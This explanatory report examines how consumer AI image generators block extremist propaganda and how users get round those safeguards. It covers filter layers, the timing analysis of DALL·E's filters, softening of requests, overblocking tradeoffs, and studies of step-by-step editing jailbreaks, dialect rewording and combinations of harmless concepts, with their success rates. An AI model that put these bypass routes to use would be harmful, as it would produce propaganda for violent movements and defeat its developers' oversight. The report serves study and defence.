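# Extremist propaganda from consumer AI image generators: how safeguards fail and how often

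## What are these tools, and what counts as extremist propaganda in a picture?

An image generator makes or edits pictures from a written request. Consumer versions run in a web browser or a phone app and require no training in drawing or software. The companies behind them forbid extremist propaganda and rely on safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a tool from making or delivering forbidden material. Some users still get such pictures by rewording a request or trying again. How often that happens depends on the tool, the kind of picture and, to a surprising degree, what one counts.

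### Using an image generator

The user types a prompt, a request in ordinary words, and the tool returns a picture. Microsoft's *Bing Image Creator and Bing Video Creator Terms of Use* call the result a "Creation". In its terms for the Copilot assistant, Microsoft (2025) also counts any images, files, voice or video the user sends as part of the prompt.

Someone making a poster for a village fair might ask for a striped tent at dusk, then, after seeing the result, ask for the same tent with a warmer sky and the date across the top. They might also upload a photograph of the field and ask the tool to put the tent in it. Each follow-up is a new prompt, and later prompts may shape the finished poster as much as the first.

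Editing of this kind is fairly recent in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a safety document for the image generator launched that March, lists three abilities that set the tool apart from the company's older DALL·E models and brought new risks: transforming a picture that the user supplies, making images that could pass for photographs, and following detailed instructions, including those for lettering. ChatGPT Images 2.0, the subject of OpenAI's *System Card* (2026), handles dense text and has a "thinking mode" that can search the web and make several images from a single prompt. Better lettering matters for propaganda because a recruitment poster needs a legible slogan.

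Four companies run the best-known consumer image generators in late 2026. OpenAI's is built into ChatGPT and Google's into Gemini. Microsoft offers Image Creator and Copilot, and xAI, which now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI, offers Grok. There seem to be no public figures for ranking them by use. Video generators are a separate class of product, but they matter here because much of the published testing concerns them. One of the most tested, OpenAI's Sora, has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026).

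### Propaganda, and why it so often takes the form of a picture

Extremist propaganda is material that promotes a violent or supremacist movement, its symbols, its heroes or its attacks. Most of the difficulty is in judging whether a picture promotes these things or only shows them. A cheerful cartoon of a bomber promotes the bombing even if it shows no violence, but a press photograph of the bombing does not.

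Much of the extreme-right material comes from accelerationists, violent extremists who believe people should use attacks and disorder to hasten society's collapse. (Technology enthusiasts use "accelerationism" for something unrelated, the wish for faster technical progress.) In *Weapons of Mass Hate Dissemination*, Borgonovo (2024) examined a loose network of accelerationist channels on the messaging service Telegram and described followers who see no chance of a political solution. They believe that the existing order must fall before anything can replace it, and that violence is the chief means of bringing it down. Propaganda for this audience has little need to win over a majority, because a few people who come to admire violence are enough. Borgonovo describes pictures of Second World War German soldiers on these channels as persuading viewers that violence is beautiful as well as necessary.

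Style is part of what makes a picture recognisable as extremist propaganda. One picture that Borgonovo reproduces shows a masked man in combat gear beside the opening line of the manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, the American bomber known as the Unabomber. The typeface is one that a neo-Nazi propagandist favours and that terrorist groups have adopted in their own material. An outsider could mistake the picture for a video game cover, but followers recognise the mask, the lettering and the quotation, and know which cause it supports.

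A meme, by contrast, is a joke in a fixed visual format that users copy and alter, and people who post one can say they were only joking. Borgonovo found that the most popular formats on the Telegram channels were two cartoon characters, one from a comic and the other from a fast-food advertisement, which were harmless until the far right took them over about a decade earlier. *‘It’s Over! White People are Finished’* (Bowes, 2024) describes an example from the politics board of the message site 4chan, where a user summed up the accelerationist argument in a single drawing. The user took a stock cartoon in which one figure is about to reach a goal when another seizes him, and labelled the first figure "globalists" and the second as the collapse of complex systems.

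Extremist propaganda also praises past attackers. Borgonovo notes that many of these channels treat Kaczynski as a saint. In VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026), Stuart Macdonald and Allysa Czerwinsky describe AI-made pictures that place extreme-right terrorists in cute or everyday scenes, typically with the number of people they murdered printed on top. They argue that these banal scenes dull viewers to mass killing. The scenes also make the pictures hard for technology companies to detect.

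AI-made jihadist propaganda looks very different. Macdonald and Czerwinsky found that it mostly avoids gore and human faces and favours lions, horses and armed riders, usually accompanied by religious chants that guide how followers interpret the image. A safeguard trained to recognise one movement's propaganda may therefore be of little use against another's.

Pictures also spread further than pamphlets. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) that images cross language barriers and can shock or delight in a way that text does not. She was writing about images in general, not extremist ones in particular.

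### What the companies forbid, and what they allow

All four companies forbid support for terrorism, but their wording differs. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit using its services for "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence". The more detailed *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, bars them from creating content that praises, endorses or aids extremist agendas that promote violence. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) also bans glorifying terrorism or terrorist organisations. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is narrower. It bans users from generating content that "facilitates" violent extremism or terrorism, so it may not cover an admiring portrait of a dead attacker, though a separate clause on hatred may.

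Microsoft has the broadest written ban. Its content policy for Image Creator forbids praise, support and recruitment, and also any picture that shows a terrorist act, whatever the picture's point of view. Definitions of terrorists and violent extremists appear in Microsoft's *Policies*, the general rules for its consumer services, which also apply to AI-made content. Microsoft uses a United Nations Security Council list to identify terrorists and terrorist groups, and it defines violent extremists as people who embrace "an ideology of violence or violent hatred towards another group". The second definition probably matters more for the pictures described above, since a lone gunman or a nameless online network is unlikely to appear on a UN list.

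xAI's rule is the least extensive of the four. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), effective since 14 August, prohibits promoting critical harm to human life, "including pro-terrorist activities", and content that is illegal where the user is. It does not ban hate speech or extremism by name. The other three companies all ban hateful content. Google forbids "hatred or hate speech", OpenAI forbids hateful content aimed at protected groups, and Microsoft also lists symbols widely recognised as signs of hatred or racial superiority. A supremacist poster that threatens nobody would break the rules at these three companies, but a complaint to xAI would have to rely on local law or on a general clause about "harmful, or abusive activities". Anyone comparing the tools has to decide whether to judge them all by one standard or each by its own policy, and that choice can change which tool looks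 worst.

Exceptions for legitimate work vary just as much. OpenAI allows its models to discuss extremism critically or factually in news reporting, historical analysis and education. Google says that it "may make exceptions" on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Google's *We’re updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* also mentioned journalistic and academic uses. Microsoft's general rules have exceptions for newsgathering, education, science, research and art, but its Image Creator policy has none. An illustrator who wants to show a historical bombing in a school textbook could therefore cite an exception in the general rules and still break the Image Creator policy. SpaceXSI states no such exception.

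These exceptions exist to limit overblocking, the refusal of legitimate requests from people such as historians, journalists and teachers. They also make safeguarding much harder, because subject matter alone is no longer enough to decide whether to block a request.

### One symbol in two pictures

Under OpenAI's 2025 addendum, users may generate hateful symbols in "a critical, educational, or otherwise neutral context" so long as they do not clearly praise or endorse extremist agendas. A teacher preparing a lesson on Germany in the 1930s may therefore generate a street with swastika flags in the windows, but the rule forbids a poster that puts the same flag behind a heroic young man with an invitation to join. Google and Microsoft can reach the same result through their exceptions for education. OpenAI also added stronger protections against extremist content for users it believes to be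 under 18. National laws are separate and differ between countries.

OpenAI decided against a total ban on the swastika, although a ban would be simpler to enforce. Jang explained that the symbol also appears in genuinely educational and cultural settings, and that removing it altogether could "erase meaningful conversations". The company chose to keep refining its technical methods for distinguishing misuse from legitimate use.

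In text, that distinction is at least visible. The *Model Spec* includes an example in which a user asks for a specimen of propaganda against an ethnic group and an explanation of the harm it does. The answer may quote propaganda if it labels it as such and criticises it, but giving the quotation with no critical framing is a violation. A picture seldom has room for that context. The teacher's framing is in the worksheet and in what the teacher tells the class, which the image generator will not see. Anyone can also save the classroom drawing without that framing and add a slogan in another program.

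Much of the material between the lesson and the poster is borderline content, which serves an extremist message while staying within the law or a platform's rules. A user who obtains it has not, strictly speaking, bypassed a safeguard.

### Circumvention, and three meanings of "easy"

Circumvention, often called jailbreaking, means obtaining forbidden material despite the safeguards. It can be as simple as rewording a request, or it can involve software that searches for wording a filter will miss. All four companies prohibit it. OpenAI also prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", and SpaceXSI exempts only people with its written consent or members of an official red team, people a company appoints to attack its own product. Independent researchers who test these tools without permission may therefore be breaking the same terms as propagandists.

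Reports on the subject often describe circumvention as easy, and the word can mean at least three things.

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, put 50 antisemitic, hateful or extremist prompts to four video generators between August and October 2025 and reported the results in *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs*. The strictest generator, Sora 2, refused 30 prompts, and its predecessor, Sora 1, refused none. Their compliance rates, meaning the share of requests for which a tool produced something instead of refusing, were therefore 40 per cent and 100 per cent. The compliance rate can overstate how much propaganda a tool produces. The ADL noted that the videos varied in how closely they matched the prompts, and some tools use softening, which means rewriting a request or altering the picture to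 weaken or remove the forbidden part. A stricter measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a human or machine judge decides produced forbidden material.

"Easy" can also mean that success takes few attempts. A tool can block more than 99 in 100 hostile requests and still fail against someone who keeps trying for an afternoon. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 in its standard mode by generating 3,112 images from prompts it had written to break its rules. The prompts covered every category of harm that the company tracks, and there is no separate figure for extremism. By OpenAI's automated grading, 27 of the images, or about 0.9 per cent, were forbidden and would have got past all the filters. If every attempt were an independent draw with that probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly 8 per cent after ten attempts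 and 58 per cent after a hundred. Real attempts are not independent, though. A user who learns from each refusal should do better than the formula, one whose account the company suspends will do worse, and some requests may never succeed.

The remaining meaning concerns skill. The ADL wrote that "anyone" can now make extremist videos with these tools, and its test partly supports that, since the analysts only typed text prompts and needed no programming. But the analysts were specialists who used terms, symbols and names that circulate among extremists, many of which the ADL said were obscure enough that engineers might not know them. A committed extremist already knows such references, but a curious teenager may not. A method that depends on custom software requires technical skill instead, so it might succeed nearly every time in a laboratory and still be too difficult for most people who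 make propaganda.

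## How does an image generator decide what to refuse?

A consumer image generator usually checks a request several times before the user receives a picture, and any one of the checks can stop it. The checks use different information. OpenAI's rules allow the teacher's picture of a 1930s street with swastika flags but forbid another user's recruitment poster with the same flag.

### One request, several checks

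The simplest prompt filter is a list of forbidden words. Software rejects any request that contains one, which takes a fraction of a second and costs almost nothing. The list contains no information about how a user means a word, so the filter cannot tell the lesson from the poster. It refuses both requests if the flag's name is on the list and allows both if it isn't. Such lists are crude but still in use. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), which covers the video generator, includes blocklists among the safeguards that the company adjusted after outside testers attacked the product.

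Most prompt filters now also use classifiers, which are programs trained on labelled examples to score how likely a request is to break the rules. The system refuses any request that scores above a threshold set by the company. Because a classifier processes the whole sentence, it may be able to distinguish a request about a history lesson from one for a recruitment poster. But it processes only the text, before the image is generated, so it cannot check the image itself or whether a user who mentions a lesson is a teacher.

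OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes two rounds of checks on the request. Classifiers screen it first. A "safety reasoning model", which OpenAI trained to apply its content policies to text and images, then examines the text again along with any attached image. For the next version, OpenAI added a combined analysis of the attached image and the written instruction, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. This makes sense for an editing tool, since a harmless photograph and a harmless instruction can together produce a harmful edit.

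In ChatGPT, a request also passes through a language model before it reaches the image generator. OpenAI called this chat model the "first line of defense" when it launched the generator built into GPT-4o in March 2025. The chat model can use the conversation as context, such as the teacher's ten-minute discussion of a lesson plan. It can decline to call the image generator. In some systems the chat model can also rewrite the request, which is how much of the softening happens. The user who wants the poster might get a young man on a hillside with no flag or slogan. The chat model still relies on what the user has told it, which may be false.

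The image model is also a safeguard if its developer has trained it to avoid certain content. *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card for the generator better known as Nano Banana 2, lists filtering of the training data, further training on examples, and reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback, which rewards a model for preferred answers. Such measures make some pictures less likely but don't forbid any particular one. They are also imprecise with symbols. If a developer removed every swastika from the training data, the teacher's street would probably come out wrong as well.

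An output filter examines the finished picture before the user receives it. It is the only check in the sequence that works on the picture itself, which is what the rules are about, so it can catch a prohibited poster even when the prompt seemed harmless. However, it runs only after the company has paid to make the picture, and it cannot detect whether the user will put the picture in a worksheet or post it on a Telegram channel.

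Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, describe broadly the same three safeguards in GPT-Image-2 (the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0) and Nano Banana 2: classifiers that check the prompt, moderation of the finished picture, and training that discourages the image model from producing prohibited content.

Account warnings and bans act on the user instead of the picture. They can take weeks of activity into account, so repeated requests for refused posters can count for more than a single one. For Sora 2, OpenAI combined automated detection with human review to find patterns of misuse, applied penalties, and gave users notice and a chance to respond. The card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 mentions monitoring and enforcement in general terms but describes account suspensions only for biological misuse, so it is unclear what happens to a user who keeps asking for extremist posters.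 If a banned user opens a new account, the new account's record cannot show that the company banned them before.

### How researchers inferred the layers of DALL·E

Companies describe these layers in outline but seldom say exactly how they work. In *Exposing the Guardrails*, Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025) tried to work out from outside how the layers were arranged in two older OpenAI generators, DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3. OpenAI has since moved on to newer models, so the findings describe past systems, but the paper remains one of the more detailed outside accounts of how a commercial image generator's safeguards fit together.

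The researchers first sent the same 84 requests to DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3. The requests came from earlier research on unsafe pictures in general and were not a test of extremist propaganda. The two systems agreed on 65 requests, accepting 47 and rejecting 18. Of the other 19, DALL·E 3 alone rejected 11 and DALL·E 2 alone rejected 8. These disagreements suggest that the systems used different filters, even though they rejected similar numbers of requests overall (29 for DALL·E 3 and 26 for DALL·E 2).

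Another possible explanation was that DALL·E 3 still had the old filter but applied it to gentler text, because a language model rewrote each request before the image was drawn. To test this, Villa and colleagues took 100 of the most harmful-looking rewritten prompts that DALL·E 3 had accepted and gave them directly to DALL·E 2, which rejected 23. The old filter could not have been checking the rewritten text in DALL·E 3, or it would have stopped those 23 there too.

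Some of the 19 disagreements may have been due to chance, because Villa and colleagues noticed that DALL·E 3 sometimes rejected a request and later accepted the identical one, or the reverse. They attributed this to the language model, which chooses its words partly at random. The case for different filters is stronger than the count alone would make it, because it also rests on how long the systems took to refuse.

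Checking a word against a list is much faster than generating and inspecting a picture, so the time a refusal takes can suggest where in the process it happened. DALL·E 2 rejected all 25 forbidden words and names the researchers tried within a quarter of a second, which suggested that it used a word list. Other rejections took longer and varied more in timing, which suggested a second, slower check after the list. DALL·E 3 always took at least about one second to refuse. Most of its refusals came within five seconds, but a small cluster came at around 12.5 seconds, slightly after the most common delivery time for a finished picture. Those later refusals probably came from an output filter that rejected finished pictures.

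The researchers could examine the ChatGPT version of DALL·E 3 more closely because its web interface showed when the rewriting ended and the drawing began. Across 362 harmless requests, a cutoff of 4.8 seconds separated the two stages with only five misclassifications. The researchers then collected 40 error messages. Those that cited the content policy tended to arrive early, while a vaguer message about a problem with DALL·E always arrived after the cutoff, when a picture should already have existed.

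Villa and colleagues combined all this into a diagram with four possible positions for a filter: in the language model that rewrites the request, on the text, on the numerical representation of the text that guides the image model, and on the finished picture. The order of the layers is well supported, but what each filter checked is less certain because the researchers based some of the mechanisms on earlier studies and OpenAI's brief descriptions.

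### Softening in place of refusal

The rewriting stage in DALL·E 3 existed largely to produce better pictures by adding detail that users had left out, but it also turned out to work as a safeguard. Villa and colleagues measured this effect with OpenAI's public moderation tool, which scores a text from 0 to 1 in each of 11 categories of harm. They treated the 11 scores as a vector and calculated the relative change in its length after rewriting, (‖**R**‖ − ‖**O**‖) / ‖**O**‖, where **O** is the vector for the original request and **R** the vector for the rewritten one. For the 33 English-language requests that DALL·E 3 accepted in this test, the length fell by a median of 83.7 per cent and a mean of 64.5 per cent. The gap between the median and the mean suggests that the language model softened most requests heavily and some much less.

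In one example from the paper, the language model turned a blunt request for a picture of a starving, injured child into a long description of a sad young person whose portrait should inspire empathy. The score fell by about 98 per cent, although the description still included the injuries. The score measures the wording, not the resulting picture, so it would be a poor guide to an extremist poster whose description contains nothing violent or abusive.

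More recent OpenAI models are designed to soften requests. OpenAI trained ChatGPT Images 2.0 to turn hostile requests into safe ones when it runs in "thinking mode". In the company's test with rule-breaking prompts, 6.7 per cent of the pictures made in thinking mode broke its rules before any filtering, compared with 22.0 per cent in standard mode.

Softening appeals to companies because the user still gets a picture, but it has drawbacks for legitimate users. A historian who gets a refusal at least knows that the tool will not help, whereas a softened picture may leave out, without explanation, the very thing the historian wanted to show.

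### What OpenAI and Google publish about extremism

OpenAI's 2025 addendum for the GPT-4o generator mentions measures "intended to prevent attempts to generate extremist propaganda and recruitment content", but it reports results only for violent, abusive and hateful pictures combined. The system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 doesn't break down results by subject, but, unusually, it does show how much each layer of safeguards contributed.

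In the standard-mode test, an automated grader found that 685 of the 3,112 pictures broke the rules, based on the consensus of ten judgements per picture. OpenAI then measured each layer separately on those 685. The check on pictures caught 598 (87.3 per cent) and the check on prompts caught 529 (77.2 per cent). Together they caught 658 (96.1 per cent) and missed 27, which gives the company's headline failure rate of about 0.9 per cent of all 3,112 pictures.

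A second layer adds less than one might expect, because an image that gets past one check is somewhat more likely than average to get past the other. The image check missed 87 images, and the prompt check caught 60 of those, or 69 per cent, compared with 77 per cent of the whole set. In thinking mode the layers caught only 87.5 per cent of the forbidden images, perhaps because softening had already removed the easy cases. But there were far fewer forbidden images to catch, so the final failure rate was about 0.8 per cent, almost the same as in standard mode.

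The card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 now reports extremism separately and includes Images 2.0 for comparison. These are the results for Images 2.0 in four of the rows:

| Subject of the test prompts | Safe picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 76.9% | 20.5% | 2.56% |
| Hate | 82.7% | 16.9% | 0.36% |
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |
| All categories | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

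The safeguards evidently worked differently for different subjects. Filters were the main safeguard against sexual content. When a prompt sought extremist content, about three times in four the tool made a picture that the grader judged safe. Some of those pictures were presumably softened versions of the request. Others may have carried an extremist meaning that the grader did not detect, and OpenAI acknowledges that its automated labels may contain errors.

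Both versions of Images 2.5 scored zero for forbidden extremist pictures, down from 2.56 per cent. OpenAI does not disclose how many extremism prompts it used, but the number was probably small. All the extremism percentages fit a set of just 39 prompts, in which 2.56 per cent would be a single picture. If the set was that small, a tool with a true failure rate of about 7 per cent would still have a one in twenty chance of a perfect score. OpenAI reports that none of the differences in forbidden pictures shown was statistically significant. The hate set appears to be larger, judging by its percentages, and the rate there was 0.36 per cent for all three models.

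OpenAI also does not say what it counted as extremism rather than hate, or where it set its thresholds. Images 2.6 followed in November 2026 and, according to OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, has its own system card.

Google publishes much less. The safety policies in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) cover hate speech, such as content that dehumanises members of protected groups, and harassment, such as encouraging violence against people. The list is not exhaustive, and it does not name extremism or terrorism, though Google's general policy on AI use does. The card reports that specialist teams looked for weak points and that evaluators from outside the development team ran further checks, but it gives no results from either. It does include nine comparisons with rival models on picture quality and editing, with margins of error.

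For more on safety, the card refers the reader to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), which covers the underlying language model. The figures in that card are for written answers and show only changes from an older model, without starting values. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), for the generator known as Nano Banana Pro, has the same list of policies and also gives no safety figures. People outside Google therefore can't use these cards to tell whether its safeguards are weaker than OpenAI's.

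### Why not block more?

A company could stop nearly all extremist images by refusing every request even loosely related to extremism. But extremist requests are almost certainly a very small share of the total, so wrongly refusing even a small percentage of the others affects many people.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that an image generator receives 10 million requests and 1,000 of them (1 in 10,000) seek extremist propaganda. A filter that catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest would stop 950 extremist requests, miss 50, and block about 100,000 legitimate ones. It would block about 105 legitimate requests for every extremist request it stopped.

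At that ratio, if the company suspended every user whose request the filter blocked, nearly all the suspended users would be innocent. It is much safer to look for repeated misuse and have a person review the cases.

The company can move the threshold. Lowering it makes the filter refuse requests with lower scores, so it catches more propaganda but also blocks more lessons. Raising it does the opposite. No setting avoids both errors, because the two kinds of request overlap. A documentary about a terrorist group and an advertisement for it, for example, may share most of their words and much of their imagery. Two more invented settings show how this tradeoff might look.

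| Threshold | Extremist requests caught | Legitimate requests blocked | Extremist requests missed | Legitimate users' requests lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (lenient) | 80% | 0.1% | 200 | about 10,000 |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 50 | about 100,000 |
| Low (strict) | 99% | 5% | 10 | about 500,000 |

Going from the lenient setting to the middle one stops 150 more extremist requests, but blocks 600 more legitimate requests for each one stopped. Going from the middle setting to the strict one stops only 40 more, and blocks 10,000 more legitimate requests for each. The exact numbers are only illustrative, but stricter filters typically block more legitimate requests for each additional extremist request they stop, because the last few extremist requests are the ones that most resemble legitimate ones. A company can reduce both errors at once with better information or a better classifier, but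 not by changing the threshold.

The middle setting is close to one published result. OpenAI reported that the safeguards on its video generator Sora 2 blocked 96.82 per cent of forbidden videos in a combined category of extremism and hate, and let through 99.11 per cent of harmless ones. It made the videos by running its testers' prompts through a version of the model without the usual refusals. Applied to the 10 million imaginary requests, those rates would produce 32 misses and about 89,000 wrongful blocks. The second number is probably too high for ordinary use, because the harmless videos in such a test are likely to resemble forbidden ones more than everyday requests do.

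One of OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o image generator used 1,266 examples involving violence, abuse or hate, which the company built from outside testers' attempts to break the safeguards. With only the filters on prompts and pictures, the system produced forbidden material in 8.6 per cent of the relevant cases and wrongly refused 8.3 per cent of acceptable requests. When OpenAI allowed the chat model to refuse as well, forbidden output fell to 4.8 per cent and wrongful refusals rose to 20.5 per cent.

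The same extra layer made little difference on a separate set of prompts, covering all subjects, that was meant to resemble real use. Wrongful refusals rose from 0.4 to 0.7 per cent, and forbidden results fell from 7.1 to 6.8 per cent. Overblocking therefore affects some people more than others, which a single figure like the 1 per cent in the illustration does not show. It most affects people whose work brings them close to the forbidden subject, such as the teacher with the 1930s street, while someone designing a birthday card will hardly notice it.

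Even a very low rate adds up at the scale of these products. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools, or 10 million about every 25 minutes.

In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Joanne Jang gave a few everyday cases of overblocking, including one from before OpenAI wrote clearer guidelines, when its model refused requests to make a person in a picture look heavier and so implied that being heavy was offensive. She argued that broad restrictions always feel safest to the people who write the rules, who rarely consider what those rules stop users from making. This is a company's case for a more permissive policy, and it should carry less weight for a recruitment poster than for a portrait. But she is right that wrongly allowing a picture is more visible than wrongly refusing one, since a forbidden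 picture can end up in a newspaper, while a teacher who gets a refusal will probably look for a photograph instead.

Companies can also offer more than one threshold. Kharlapenko and colleagues found two moderation levels in the GPT-Image models they tested through OpenAI's developer interface, a stricter default and a much more permissive option. A failure rate measured at one level is weak evidence of the rate at the other. OpenAI published a rate of wrongful refusals for its GPT-4o image generator in 2025, but the system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't include one, so outsiders can no longer tell how many legitimate pictures the generators block to achieve their low failure rates.

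## Why do safeguards that stop a direct request fail against repeated and reworded ones?

A direct request for a recruitment poster is easy to catch because the wording, the conversation and the finished picture all point to the same purpose, so any layer of the safeguards may detect it. When the user rewords the request or builds it up over several attempts (iterative prompting), some layers lose the information they relied on, although the user still wants the same poster. Several weaknesses can cause this, but most of the research on them concerns written text or harmful pictures in general, so it is a better guide to how safeguards fail than to how often they fail with extremist material.

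### Words and meaning

A classifier may learn to detect harmful words instead of harm if most of the harmful examples in its training data contain such words. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) measured this for written hate speech in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds moderation systems, but the test sentences came from public collections that native speakers had written or checked.

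They used two kinds of sentence. The harmless kind shares its vocabulary with hate speech, as when someone quotes an insult in order to condemn it. The hateful kind contains no slur, swear word or explicit insult. A filter that tracked meaning would allow the first and stop the second. These are the English results for five openly available systems:

| System | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences missed |
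|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% | 60.7% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% |

The word list did worse than random guessing. PolyGuard caught almost every hateful sentence, but it also flagged most of the harmless ones. To measure how well each system told the two apart, regardless of how strict it was, Sabadin and colleagues calculated how often it gave a hateful sentence a higher score than a harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. The best result for any system in any of the eleven languages was PolyGuard's 0.87 in English, compared with an accuracy of 0.99 for individual native speakers. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than the native speakers. The test was somewhat unfair to the last three systems in the table, which were designed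 to screen requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech.

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) provides the best evidence for image requests. The audit used a language model to rewrite 4,616 requests in five English dialects while keeping the scene the same. One open-source classifier wrongly flagged 15.6 per cent of the harmless requests in standard English and 43.8 per cent in one of the dialects. OpenAI's public moderation tool missed most of the harmful requests, detecting 30.0 per cent in standard English and up to 4.6 percentage points fewer in dialect.

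When Kim and colleagues added random typing errors that changed the text by a similar amount on a standard numerical measure of meaning, the classifier's rate of false alarms hardly moved, so unfamiliar spelling was not the cause. The image generator made about equally harmful pictures with or without dialect, so the classifier's decisions depended on something that made little difference to the picture. The researchers did not test any complete consumer product, and native speakers did not check the dialect versions.

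This kind of error can be at least partly fixed. A classifier that Kim and colleagues trained only on standard English got 68 per cent of cases right in its worst group, and one trained on an equal mix of dialects got almost all of them right. Adding the missing language works when developers know which variety the training data lacks, but collecting examples of every way to describe a poster is much harder.

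Figures from OpenAI suggest that prompt checks become less useful once the obvious cases are removed. In the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0, which first softens many hostile requests, the prompt check caught 47.8 per cent of the requests that still led to forbidden images, about 29 percentage points fewer than in standard mode. The rate for the image check fell by only about 10 points, to 76.9 per cent.

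### Harmless parts, harmful whole

A picture can be hateful even if a filter would allow each thing in it separately. In *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) assembled 51 pairs of ordinary things that are harmless separately but carry a harmful meaning together. The largest of the six groups, with 14 pairs, concerns hate speech and discrimination. The researchers counted a failure only when the picture contained both things and conveyed the harmful meaning.

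GPT-Image-2 avoided this in only about 16 per cent of 510 written requests. This is not a failure rate for ChatGPT, because Zhang and colleagues used the developer interface. They also had a model they had trained themselves judge the pictures, and some of the pairs depend on innuendo that a company's rules might allow.

Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early open-source image generator, avoided harm in 58.5 per cent of cases, while the more recent FLUX.1 did so in only 1.6 per cent. But Stable Diffusion drew both requested things less than half the time, and when it did, about 85 per cent of the results were harmful. Much of its apparent safety came from failing to draw what was requested. As image generators get better at following instructions, they lose this accidental protection, and safeguards have to replace it.

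Retraining filters on known combinations helps less than one might hope, because the retrained filters did worse on pairs they had not seen before. There are also too many pairs to list. A thousand everyday objects make 499,500 of them, and a pair can acquire a new meaning whenever a group adopts it as a joke. Hate and harassment were among the hardest subjects for the models in this test, probably because the harm depends on social knowledge more than on any visible object. (Pictures whose meaning lies outside the frame altogether are harder still.)

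### Judging each message alone

Editing lets a user spread a request over several messages. A filter that checks only the latest message may find nothing wrong with any of them. Some widely used moderation tools have similar limits. According to *LLaVAShield* (2025), which introduces a moderation model for whole conversations, Llama Guard 4 could assess only the last speaker in each call, and OpenAI's moderation tool accepted only one image per request.

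Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave an early demonstration in *Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Step by Step Editing*. They tested four services based on GPT-4V, GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini 1.5, all since superseded, with requests for material such as abusive, violent or pornographic pictures. Asking for the picture through a series of edits succeeded in over 60 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent for other ways of getting around the safeguards. They also found that a prompt telling the model to check itself stopped over 95 per cent of these attacks, so the models could often recognise the harm when prompted to look for it. The test does not show how well this check would work against a method its designers had not seen.

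Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *UniSAFE*, made a more controlled comparison. They wrote 781 descriptions of forbidden pictures, covering many kinds of harm, and adapted each one so that the user asked for it in a single request, through several edits, or by combining pictures. These are the attack success rates for three of the models:

| Model | Single request | Several edits | Combining pictures |
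|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 31.3% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 53.9% | 43.5% |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 17.4% | 26.1% |

Spreading the request over several steps raised the success rate against the two commercial models by 5 to 10 points, far less than the gap in the earlier study. It made success much less likely against OmniGen2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Lee and colleagues note that such models generate pictures whether or not a request is safe. Since there were few refusals to get around, the extra steps probably only gave the model more chances to stray from what the user wanted.

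*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from the network company Cisco, is the largest recent comparison of single messages with longer exchanges, though it involved no images. It tested 15 commercial chat models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 longer exchanges in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. Depending on the model, about 2 to 65 per cent of single prompts succeeded, compared with about 8 to 88 per cent of longer exchanges.

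Within those ranges, individual models differed widely, and some did better against persistent users. GPT-5.4's failure rate rose from 2.7 per cent on single prompts to 24.7 per cent in longer exchanges, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 18.1 to 73.4 per cent. All three of Amazon's Nova models improved, and Nova 2 Lite, which failed on about a third of single prompts, had the lowest rate of any model in longer exchanges, at 7.9 per cent. Turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved its rate in longer exchanges, from 88.3 to 43.5 per cent. A model's resistance to a single prompt is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to a persistent user.

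Cisco's numbers don't transfer directly to image generators. Conley and Chang tested the underlying models without the filters that a finished product would add, and they deliberately included difficult prompts. The single prompts and the longer attacks also seem to have come from different collections, so the number of messages was not the only difference. Hate speech, which is relevant to extremist propaganda, had the highest success rate of any content type in the single-prompt test, at 27.5 per cent. The same researchers had earlier found open-weight chat models two to ten times as vulnerable to longer attacks as to single prompts, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication.

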